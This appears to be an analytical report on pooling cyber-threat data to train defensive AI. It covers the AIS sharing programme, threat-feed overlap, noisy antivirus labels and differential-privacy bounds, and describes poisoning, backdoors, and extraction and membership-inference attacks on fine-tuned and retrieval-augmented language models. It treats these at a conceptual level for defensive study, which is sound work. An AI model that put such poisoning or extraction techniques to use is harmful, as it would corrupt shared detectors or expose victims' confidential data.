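# Training defensive AI on shared security data: evidence on poisoning, leakage, misuse and access

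## Shared security data and the models trained on it

Many organisations that suffer cyberattacks share part of their records of how the attacks worked with one another, a government body or a security company. The combined records can train AI models that flag malicious files, detect odd behaviour on a network or help analysts decide what to do next. Pooling the records also creates new risks. Attackers may corrupt the data or try to steal it, and the trained model may leak details that victims shared in confidence.

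Calls to pool more security data grew in 2026. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a US expert consultation, concluded that near-term advances in AI are likely to favour attackers and that defenders must share threat intelligence more effectively. More than 100 companies and organisations also called for more effective sharing in an open letter in August 2026. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI.

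A sharing scheme is any arrangement in which organisations give each other, or a central body, information about attacks. Its contributors are the organisations that supply data, the pool is their combined data, and the operator is the body that runs the pool or trains a model on it. A security company that collects data from its customers' computers also holds a pool, even if the customers don't think of themselves as members of a scheme. A defensive model is an AI model that detects, analyses or responds to attacks. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a US government handbook, summarises the case for pooling with a phrase it credits to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security: sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

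Suppose ten hospitals have suffered ransomware attacks, in which intruders encrypt files and demand payment to restore them. No single hospital has seen enough attacks to train a detector, so they pool their incident data and train a shared one.

### What goes into the pool

An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the internet address of a server from which intruders send commands, a domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, or a file's fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents). Indicators reveal less than anything else a hospital could share. Johnson and colleagues regard fingerprints as largely free of personal information. Network addresses need more care because a large set of them can show which machines communicate with each other, and an outsider may infer from this who the users are and which security products protect them. The handbook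 advises sharing the attacker's addresses and masking one's own.

Malware samples are the malicious files themselves. Johnson and colleagues thought these were unlikely to contain anything sensitive, though they said this depends on how targeted the malware is and how it was collected. Collection matters because people also submit files that they only suspect are malicious. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service checks each submission with more than 70 antivirus scanners, passes the results to the companies behind them, and may share the file's contents with paying customers. A nurse who uploads an odd-looking attachment may be handing over a patient's discharge letter. VirusTotal has a help page that directs people who have uploaded confidential files by accident to a contact form. Harmless documents also reach training sets in bulk. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues,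 2025) describes a public dataset for training malware detectors, built from files that users had sent to VirusTotal. It includes 500 harmless PDF documents a week for 64 weeks, or 32,000 in all.

Telemetry is the continuous record of activity that security software collects from computers and networks. Even limited telemetry is personal. *Cerberus* (2022), a study of event prediction, used one security company's opt-in records, which included a machine identifier, a time and a description for every event. Fuller logs can contain passwords, fragments of financial transactions and the addresses of websites that staff visited. In a hospital, they would show which clinician logged on to which machine, and when.

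Masking names in security logs helps protect privacy, but it can also remove the links between events that an investigator follows. *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 training exercises for analysts, built from the masked logs of a working security team in the financial sector. The exercises worked only if masking preserved the order of events and gave each machine or account the same substitute name throughout. An audit of the 16,009 masked records found 191 file paths of the kind that contain user names, three strings shaped like email addresses and 10,177 occurrences of public internet addresses. More than half of the distinct values that identified a machine, account or similar entity appeared only once, which makes them easier to trace to their source. Barbieri and colleagues treat these findings as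 reasons for review, not confirmed leaks, and they withheld the data. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), which accompanied a release of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, attributes organisations' reluctance to publish such data to the same security and privacy concerns.

Incident reports describe what the attackers did, how far they got and how the victim responded. If one hospital in a group of ten reports that intruders entered through a scanner workstation that nobody can repair until next year, the other nine learn what to check, but anyone planning another attack on that hospital learns of a way in. Barbieri and colleagues also prepared 200 incident records. They kept the category, the severity and the steps that analysts took, and withheld anything that identified people, locations, administrators or internal systems. Withholding these details is probably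 sensible for research, but it might remove what the other nine hospitals most need.

### From collection to release

EMBER2024 is a useful guide to how raw data become a model because Joyce and colleagues published their procedure along with the dataset. Each day from September 2023 to December 2024, they identified files that had reached VirusTotal for the first time, then drew a fixed number per week and discarded near-duplicates. Anybody can submit a file to VirusTotal, which makes the collection large but also means that attackers are among its contributors.

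The next step is to label each example. Joyce and colleagues rescanned files at least 30 days after they were first submitted, then called a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did. They discarded everything in between. Without the delay, 6,315 of the malicious files would have been labelled harmless, because no scanner flagged them at first. The rule also makes the new model depend on the judgement of existing products. In the hospital scheme, each hospital's own staff would label its data, and the other nine hospitals would have no easy way to check the labels. Barbieri and colleagues derived their labels from written rules about event types, signatures and reputations, and do not claim that the labels are free of errors.

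Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels. For EMBER2024, software first reduces each file to a list of up to 2,568 measurements, such as its size, text patterns and details of its digital signature. The training set covers the first 52 weeks and the test set the next 12, because malware changes and a detector must work on files newer than those it was trained on.

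Attacks are rare in real telemetry, so the few malicious records carry great weight. Only 0.11% of the records that the security company WitFoo published from five American customers were confirmed as malicious, according to iTnews' *Security firm releases 114m-record dataset built from live enterprise attack traffic*.

In federated learning, contributors keep their data, train on it themselves and send only model updates, which the operator combines. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one contributor, can change what a training process produces. Operators usually achieve it by adding random noise. The two techniques address separate problems, and an operator can use either without the other.

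Publishers of security data differ in how much they release. Joyce and colleagues published fingerprints, measurements and labels but not the files, although their code lets anyone with a VirusTotal access key download the files. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes how Microsoft replaced identifiers with random codes and blurred the times in GUIDE, its public collection of security incidents. WitFoo cleaned its records in four stages and released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, after which no operator can recall the data. Its co-founder told iTnews that he expected Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then unreleased, to absorb the records.

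An operator may instead keep the data and release only the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with American, British and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations in general to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. Taken literally, this would make the hospitals' detector, or at least its alerts, as confidential as the logs it was trained on, which would make it hard to distribute a tool meant for wide use.

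### Three designs

The hospitals could build their detector as a classifier, a model that takes a file or a stretch of network traffic and returns a score for how likely it is to be malicious. EMBER2024 is designed for training classifiers. Because a score can reveal little of anyone's documents, this design is the least likely to leak confidential data. An attacker could still use the classifier to check whether new malware would get past it. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used AI agents to test malicious code against several security products.

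Alternatively, they could take a language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next, and fine-tune it on their incident reports, which means training it further on this smaller, specialised dataset. Staff could then ask the model what an intrusion looks like or which step to take first. The danger is memorisation, in which a model retains particular training examples as well as general patterns. In an extraction attack, someone recovers those examples from the model's outputs or parameters. Deleting a memorised report from the pool does not remove it from the model.

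The remaining option, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the reports in a searchable store. When someone asks a question, software finds the passages that best match it and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The system can leak a report that the model never trained on, because the model can copy from the retrieved passages. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which answers included sensitive passages that nobody had explicitly asked for.

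Filtering the store only partly prevents extraction. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), an attack still achieved a 24.6% extraction rate, on the paper's own measure, against a filter strict enough to discard about half of the relevant documents. Discarding that many also harms ordinary answers. Some defences work on the answer instead of the search. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) evaluates its defence partly by how many of 250 extraction attempts still extract text word for word.

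Lookup has one clear advantage over fine-tuning, because an operator can delete a report, or restrict it to certain readers, without retraining anything. A leak is easier to cause with lookup but harder to repair with fine-tuning, so it is not obvious which the ten hospitals should prefer.

### Who can do harm

Sharing security data and training models on it creates four risks. Poisoning means corrupting a model by placing chosen data in its training set. It may lower the model's accuracy generally or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present. Leakage means that contributors' information escapes through the model. Besides extraction, it includes membership inference, working out whether a given record was in the training set. Membership can reveal more in security data than in most other data. If a hospital's incident is in a ransomware detector's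 training set, the hospital suffered a ransomware attack, and it may have told nobody outside the scheme. Dual-use uplift is the help that data or a model built for defence gives an attacker beyond what the attacker already has. Wrongful access is the use of the pool or the model by people the contributors never agreed to admit, or for purposes they never agreed to.

| Party | What it can reach | Main risks | In the hospital scheme |
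|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest contributor | Its own records and labels, and usually the shared model | Poisoning; leakage of other contributors' data | A member's false labels teach the detector to pass one group's ransomware |
| Curious operator | The whole pool, or the updates in federated learning | Wrongful access; leakage | The company running the detector studies the logs to decide what to sell to each hospital |
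| User of the finished model | Its answers, sometimes its parameters | Leakage; dual-use uplift | A subscriber questions the model until a victim's name appears |
| Outsider who steals the pool | Everything in storage | Wrongful access, then dual-use uplift | A criminal group reads which weaknesses remain open |

These roles overlap in practice. An intruder who controls one hospital's network can act as a dishonest contributor even if everyone who works there is honest. The outsider also has more to gain as the scheme grows. One example is Gold Eagle, a US federal clearinghouse for information on AI-related cyber threats. Siskind and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, warned that its single store of sensitive vulnerability information would become a high-value target, and asked for strict access controls from the start.

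Measures that protect contributors from one party can expose the shared data to another. Contributors often want anonymity, and Johnson and colleagues accept that it may persuade them to share more. But they add that recipients who don't know where reports came from may be unable to tell whether matching reports are independent. In the hospital scheme, anonymity would hide a victim's identity from a curious operator, but it would also hide the identity of anyone poisoning the data.

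### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose the hospitals' managers ask whether one dishonest member could spoil the detector, and whether the detector could expose a member. They could learn from records of existing sharing schemes how many organisations take part and what they send, which would help them judge whether to expect ten full sets of logs. But the number of indicators shared is almost no evidence of how a model trained on them behaves.

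Formal results bear on both questions more directly. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If the hospitals' data break an assumption, its guarantee no longer applies, and the hospitals can't tell this from the proof itself.

An experiment starts from a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see, what they can change and what they want. For poisoning, it also sets the dose, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. A successful attack under those conditions proves that the danger exists, but a failed one proves less, because a more skilful attacker might have succeeded. Researchers also rely heavily on synthetic or old data, as Barbieri and colleagues complain, because companies cannot release their raw logs, so a result from a public dataset may not hold for a hospital. Tests of dual-use uplift also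 need to measure what the same attackers could do without the model.

Pilots involve real organisations and networks, so they reveal costs and failures that a simulation on one computer would miss. The participants normally know and trust each other, which limits what pilots can show about hostile members.

Only incident reports record what attackers and careless insiders have actually done. But victims have good reasons to keep quiet, and a well-hidden backdoor goes unreported because nobody has found it, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Laws, contracts and access rules set out what each party may do with the data and who is responsible for a breach. The evidence on whether the parties comply comes from the records and the incident reports.

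## Records of sharing schemes in operation

The hospitals could start by studying existing schemes. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US government service, has the fullest public record, because the 2015 law behind it required inspectors general to report on it every two years. The contents of shared data matter for AI because systems that analyse threats use them. *Redefining Cyber Threat Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* (Barrios-González, Aguiar-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine outside feeds, data from sharing centres and an organisation's own logs.

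### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs it. Participants connect their security software to the service and exchange threat indicators automatically in a standard format. Software screens submissions for personal information and passes doubtful cases to a person. CISA removes the contributor's identity, adds a score that recipients can use to filter out weak entries, and distributes the result in real time. One collection of indicators is for federal agencies, another is open to every participant, and a small one is for outside organisations that have signed a further agreement.

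The latest audit by the department's inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), covers the period through the end of 2024. Its totals combine indicators with "defensive measures", such as techniques for blocking an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Entries shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
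| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Two contributors account for most of the change in the last column since 2021. The total fell sharply in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million entries, stopped sharing. The Washington Times (2024) attributed this to unspecified security concerns about moving the agency's data into AIS. The total recovered in 2024 because a security platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its own customers. The platform supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

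The recovery is smaller than it looks. The company's share is about 4.4 million entries in each collection, so these are probably the same entries counted twice. Everyone else supplied about 1.5 million entries in 2024, compared with 1.05 million in 2023. A model trained on the 2024 public collection would mostly learn what one company's customers had encountered and inherit that company's mistakes. DHS OIG worried that the programme would shrink again if its main contributor left.

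Recipients use only part of the pool. In the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from seven departments and offices recorded what each had received through AIS. The Justice Department's intake fell by a third, from 184,310 entries in 2023 to 123,172 in 2024, while the pool grew almost tenfold. The Treasury's security operations centre chose not to receive entries through AIS, and complained that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Commerce officials said that many entries lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant.

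Despite these complaints, the inspectors general rated most of the sharing as timely and adequate. I would put little weight on that rating.

 

DHS OIG checked 17 unclassified entries for each year, and even if all 17 were sound, the true rate of bad entries could be as high as 16%. The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all private organisations. The participants interviewed called AIS useful, but those who reply to auditors are probably more satisfied than those who don't.

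The programme costs about $1 million a month. The 2015 law's protections for companies that share data remain in force until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA has said it would keep AIS online even if the law lapsed.

### Overlap, delay and false entries

Companies and volunteers also sell or publish lists of indicators, known as threat feeds. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, compared public and commercial feeds on measures including volume, delay, accuracy and coverage. According to a summary in *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), most of the feeds had no indicators in common, and they contained many false positives (harmless items listed as malicious). Li and colleagues concluded that using such data for its stated purposes had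 "significant limitations and challenges".

Paid feeds also have gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial services that both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. Their indicators for those groups overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When both services listed an indicator, one had it about a month before the other.

Low overlap might mean that each service sees a small part of a very large number of threats. Suppose two services each list 1,000 genuine indicators, drawn independently from everything a threat group uses, and 30 appear on both lists. The group would then have about 1,000 × 1,000 / 30, or 33,000, indicators, and the two services together would hold about 6% of them. Pooling would help a great deal in that case, though the pool would still be a small sample. But low overlap might also mean that much of each list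 is wrong, in which case pooling would mostly combine errors. The overlap figures are consistent with either explanation.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) tested for false alarms more directly. It matched ten kinds of public source against 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure from 2010 to 2024 and 12 control cases with no publicly reported harm, most of them serious vulnerabilities.

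- Research from security companies covered 42 of the attacks and 4 of the controls.
- One class of US government alerts covered 15 attacks and none of the controls, with a median lead of 32 days.
- The national vulnerability database covered 11 attacks and 11 of the controls. A model that treated its entries as signs of a coming attack would raise false alarms constantly.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the sources performed. The study included an attack only if at least one public source had carried a related signal by the day it happened, and the coverage figures also count signals that appeared afterwards. With only 12 controls, a source that raised no false alarms in the study could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 22%.

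Delay also varies with the source. *TIBlender* (2026) compared indicators gathered from social media over 31 days with six public feeds. Of the 1,126 indicators found in both, 18.7% appeared on social media first. Expert reports can take much longer. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps that security companies and independent analysts had publicly described. Of these apps, 10.74% appeared in a report within 30 days of first reaching VirusTotal, and 28.34% took more than a year. The companies may have known about some of them privately for much of that time.

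### Antivirus verdicts as labels

The labels used to train a detector usually come from VirusTotal, whose antivirus engines often disagree. Most researchers settle the disagreement by setting a minimum number of engines that must flag a file, such as the five used for EMBER2024, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025). A higher threshold gives more reliable labels but misses much more malware, a trade-off that *MH-1M* (2025) describes for Android apps. Some malware would fail any threshold, such as the samples of Gigabud in the AndroTruth collection that no engine flagged. Gigabud is one of the malware families that engines detect least.

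VirusTotal's partner companies often disagree about which internet domains to flag. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked about 1.07 million domains with VirusTotal. At least one partner flagged 94,662 of them, but all the partners agreed on only 141. For many of the disputed domains, more than 80% of the partners saw nothing wrong.

Tools that inspect different things can disagree even more. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 add-ons for AI agents. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of them and SkillSpector flagged 48.71%, and there was very little overlap among the add-ons that the three scanners flagged. A model trained on one scanner's verdicts would therefore learn to flag different add-ons from a model trained on another's.

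Verdicts also change. The number of engines that flag a file can move unpredictably over time, which makes a fixed threshold hard to choose, as *From Attachments to SEO* (2023), a study of deceptive PDF files, points out. Bai and colleagues cite a case in which researchers rescanned Drebin, an older collection of Android malware. About 19% of the family labels no longer matched the originals. (A family is a group of malicious programs with a common origin or shared code.)

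### What wrong labels do to training

Random labeling errors do little harm. Suppose that chance flips a fraction η of the labels in a set of files marked malicious or harmless, and that a model misclassifies a fraction e of the files. The model disagrees with the recorded label when it is right and the label is flipped, or when it is wrong and the label is intact, so its measured error is (1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)e. If 10% of labels are flipped, a model with a true error of 2% has a measured error of 11.6%, and a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 14%. The better model has the lower measured error as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so training can still find it with enough data.

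Label errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. If the labels mark every sample of one ransomware family as harmless, a model that misses the family has a lower measured error than one that catches it, and more data labelled the same way won't help. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates random noise from stronger kinds, including one in which an adversary may change the example as well as its label.

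Bai and colleagues compared their experts' family labels with those from one antivirus engine, Kaspersky, and from AVClass2 and ClarAVy, two tools that combine the verdicts of many engines. They then trained a classifier to name each app's family, using either the labels from each source or the experts' labels with artificial errors added at that source's error rate. When trained on the experts' labels without added errors, the classifier was about 97% accurate.

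| Source of labels | Labels that conflict with the experts' | Accuracy with the real labels | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with errors that copy the source's usual confusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 55.2% | 44.5% | 81.4% | 54.2% |
| AVClass2 | 42.5% | 56.6% | 86.0% | 79.8% |
| ClarAVy | 37.1% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 84.6% |

A second classifier gave the same ordering. With random errors, it stayed above 80% accuracy even when more than half of its labels were wrong. Patterned errors lowered its accuracy more, and the real labels lowered it the most.

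Part of the loss comes from naming differences. If a source consistently uses a different name for a family, the classifier scores zero on that family even if it groups the apps correctly. On a measure of grouping alone, the score still fell from about 97% to between 76% and 86%. The experts' labels come from company reports, which can also conflict. The researchers dropped one app because they could not tell whether Kaspersky or IBM had named it correctly.

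AVClass2 and ClarAVy gave the same wrong malware family for 25.38% of the apps that both had labelled, probably because they draw on the same engines, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment tested family labels, and such errors would matter much less to a detector that only separates malicious files from harmless ones than to a language model that tells hospital staff which malware they are facing. For example, ClarAVy labelled 145 samples of Godfather, a banking trojan, as its predecessor Cerberus, and a model trained on those labels would confidently repeat the mistake.

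General-purpose methods for finding and correcting wrong labels work less well on malware because its features are so numerous and complex, according to *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026). Researchers have built specialised versions, some of which train several models and look for labels that conflict with the models' predictions. These methods probably work best on isolated mistakes, because an error that covers a whole malware family appears consistent in every model's training data.

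### Sharing centres and the Cyber Threat Alliance

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are membership bodies for single sectors such as banking, health or water. They publish much less about their pools of shared data than AIS does. Emeksiz and colleagues found fewer than three usable signals from sector centres and left them out of the main comparison. The study covered only public sources, and the centres send much of their material to members, so this result is not evidence that the centres miss attacks.

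Most of the public evidence about these centres is therefore testimony. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) covered a March 2026 panel with leaders of the retail, health and financial centres. Denise Anderson, who heads the health centre, recalled that in the financial centre's early days banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others. She said members shared more once they could see who was sharing. This is one person's recollection, but it is a reason for the ten hospitals to hesitate before making contributions anonymous, as AIS does.

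All three leaders thought that AI could lower the quality of what they distribute. Pam Lindemoen of the retail centre worried that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", the record of where information came from and who has handled it. The health centre was exploring the use of AI to send alerts faster and compile daily reports from public sources. Neither use involves training a detector on members' data.

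Smaller members may have little data to contribute. Starks (2026) reported in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* that Tom Dobbins, who directs the water sector's centre, named poor basic security at smaller utilities among the sector's main weaknesses. Utilities with poor basic security are unlikely to keep detailed logs, so a pool of the sector's data would probably underrepresent those that most need protection.

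The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, deals with free riders by requiring every member to contribute. In a guest post on its website, Brown (2026), an executive at the member company Trinity Cyber, wrote that his firm supplies several thousand indicators a week and receives other members' indicators and unpublished research. For comparison, the smallest AIS collection received 6,151 entries in all of 2024. The post is promotional and gives no figures on quality, and a minimum contribution rewards volume, which is easier to produce than accuracy.

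Companies' fear of the authorities probably leaves gaps in every pool. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said in September 2026 that firms share too little with the bureau, partly because they wrongly believe it passes information to regulators (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). The Justice Department had told the inspectors general much the same, adding that some companies feared antitrust trouble. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so these accounts aren't independent, and neither included a count of missing reports. If they are right, the missing incidents are not a random sample. Leatherman was especially worried about firms that handle breaches by foreign states on their own.

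### Security companies' own customers

The most common pool of shared security data is the telemetry that a security company collects from its customers. Customers install the company's product, which sends records back for the company's analysts and software to label. The company doesn't have to persuade customers to contribute, because contributing is part of using the product.

Public records show that other pools depend heavily on these companies. One of them supplied most of the data shared through AIS in 2024. Security companies' research covered far more of the attacks in the study by Emeksiz and colleagues than any other source did, although these companies also help determine which attacks become publicly known. Two companies, Zimperium and Lookout, supplied just over half of the apps in AndroTruth.

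The volume of data a security company collects is a poor guide to what a model can learn from it, because so few of the records come from attacks, as in WitFoo's release. Companies still often advertise that volume and credit it for the quality of their detection. Their claims about accuracy are marketing unless outsiders can test them, and outsiders rarely can because they lack the data and the labels. Microsoft has made some checking possible by publishing GUIDE, a masked collection of its customers' incidents, though Microsoft chose what to release.

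A single company's pool has advantages for training because the records share one format and one organisation can correct the labels. But the labels may reflect that organisation's habits, as the Kaspersky figures suggest, and customers have little way of knowing what the company trains on their data.

### The missing outcomes

None of these records shows how many attacks sharing has prevented. The inspectors general had to report how often prosecutors used information shared under the 2015 law, but the Justice Department told them it did not track this. Senior prosecutors could not recall a case in which such information had served as evidence. Prosecutions are a poor measure of defence, though, because blocked attacks seldom reach court. Jin, Kim and colleagues, in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gathered about six million records from public sources in the format that AIS uses, and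 noted that few studies had examined whether such data help to stop attacks.

Expert opinion does not fill the gap. For its November 2026 assessment, GAO convened specialists from government, industry and universities over several days, and they raised data quality as a problem alongside insufficient sharing. The assessment lists 16 policy options, including better sharing, without ranking them. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI defends or attacks, so even an operator with excellent data would struggle to prove that its model had improved.

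The most concrete benefit described at the March panel was help from other members' staff rather than shared indicators. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran attacked a small Midwestern bank that shared its name with a much larger institution. Members of the financial centre sent staff to help the bank restart.

Measuring prevention would require different records. An operator would need to log each time a shared indicator blocked something and work out whether the recipient's existing defences would have blocked it anyway. In 2025, CISA agreed to weigh the costs of AIS against its benefits and estimated that it would finish in June 2026.

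## What formal results guarantee and what they leave open

A proof can settle whether a model trained on shared data would expose one of the ten hospitals, if training meets certain conditions. Other proofs concern how well a model can learn rare attacks without memorising them, and how many dishonest members a scheme can tolerate.

### Differential privacy

Imagine that the operator trains the detector twice, once with a particular record in the pool and once without it. If the two versions were nearly indistinguishable, nobody could work out from the finished detector whether the record had been there. Training involves chance, so differential privacy compares probabilities. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

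Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually requires more noise during training. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing whether trained models are anonymous, describes δ as a small probability that the limit fails, possibly completely. Operators therefore set δ very low.

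The definition limits how much an observer can learn from the model about whether the record was in the pool. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the model equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities above. If δ is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε. Even odds can therefore rise to at most e^ε to 1, a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) derives the same limit and shows that it holds with probability 1 − δ when δ is not zero.

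| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The US standards agency NIST gives advice on reading such figures in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, values below 1 are reasonable, and values approaching 20 do not always give meaningful protection in practice.

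Differential privacy with a large ε may still stop realistic attackers, because its guarantee assumes an observer who knows every other record in the pool. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies often use an ε of 7 or more, and that values of 8 or more have still defeated the best attacks in experiments. The paper analyses an observer who knows only a larger group of records, half of which the operator picked at random for the pool. For one privacy method and some groups of records, an ε of 7.5 protected against this observer as well as an ε of 0.1 protects against one who knows every other record.

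Security data may not get the full benefit, because the intruder who attacked a hospital already knows much of what its report contains. A hospital with an unusual incident is also an outlier, and Lowy and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the data became more varied, because outliers are easier to pick out.

The guarantee also depends on correct software and a correct privacy calculation. Auditors can test both by inserting test records, attacking the model and estimating the leakage. If they find more leakage than ε allows, the software or the calculation is wrong, but a clean audit does not prove that either is right.

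### One report or one hospital

The operator has to decide what counts as "one record". If one hospital's attack appears in ten reports, each protected at ε = 0.5, removing the attack from the pool means removing all ten. Each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of e^0.5, so together they can change them by a factor of e^5, or about 148. An observer who starts from even odds could become 99% sure that the hospital had been attacked, although the advertised figure for each report is 62%. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of up to 227 in this case.

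*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) explains that a guarantee of ε for each record weakens to kε for a group of k records. It adds that the original definition of differential privacy was meant to cover everything one person contributes. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that protection per record gives the least privacy to those with the most records. In a security pool, these are probably the hospitals that suffered the longest or most frequent attacks. The operator should therefore apply the guarantee to each contributor's full set of records.

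Protecting whole contributors, rather than individual records, requires much more noise, which does the most harm in schemes with few members. According to *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025), the ratio of useful signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of contributors and shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters that training adjusts. The paper's tests with 96 contributors succeeded only when training adjusted a small part of an existing model. By the same formula, ten hospitals training the same number of parameters would have about a third of the ratio that 96 contributors have.

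Retraining on the same data also weakens the privacy guarantee. The total ε for successive analyses is at most the sum of their individual ε values. If the operator retrains the detector every month at ε = 0.5 per hospital and keeps the old reports in the pool, the total could reach 6 within a year. More precise accounting can lower this figure.

Even a small ε does not hide what other organizations' data reveal about a hospital. If intruders entered all ten hospitals through one software supplier, nine hospitals' reports would make the tenth's incident easy to guess. The same problem arises when an insurer or supplier describes a hospital's attack in its own report.

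### Rare attacks and memorisation

Hospitals gain most from pooled data on rare attacks and least from data on attacks that everyone already detects, but a model may need to memorise the rare examples to learn them well. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved this for a broad class of classification problems. In that paper, a model memorises an example's label if including the example in the training set makes the model much more likely to get it right.

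Suppose the data consist of many types, such as malware families, most of them rare. Some types will appear in the pool exactly once, and nobody can tell from a single example which of these will return. A model that ignores all of them will miss the ones that do. Feldman showed that the extra error is at least the number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong, multiplied by the expected share of future cases that belong to a given once-seen type.

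Feldman's worked example has 50,000 possible types, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. A model that fails to fit them has an error about seven percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Many types must be about as rare as one in the size of the dataset. The low overlap between threat feeds is what such a pattern would produce, although false entries would produce it too.
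- The rest of the data must not reveal the right answer. A new ransomware family may resemble old ones closely enough for a detector to flag it anyway, so the result probably matters more for naming attacks than for detecting them.
- The recorded label must be more likely to be right than any alternative.
- Future cases must follow the same frequencies as past ones. Attackers change their methods, so an attack seen once could be the start of a campaign.

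Evidence from outside security is mixed. Feldman and a co-author later found that removing memorised examples from image collections made models noticeably less accurate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes other theoretical work consistent with Feldman's but finds it unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. The theorem also weights errors by frequency, which understates the harm from missing a rare attack that shuts down a hospital.

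Under differential privacy, a model can learn about a new attack that several hospitals have reported, but it can learn very little from one hospital's report alone. Suppose a model would correctly name a new attack 5% of the time without any report of it, and the operator protects each hospital at ε = 1. If one hospital reports the attack, the model can name it at most 13.6% of the time, which is 5% multiplied by e. The limit rises to 37% if two hospitals report it and 95% if three do.

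The theorem still applies if the operator moves the rare cases to a searchable store, because the store retains them by design, but the operator keeps control of them.

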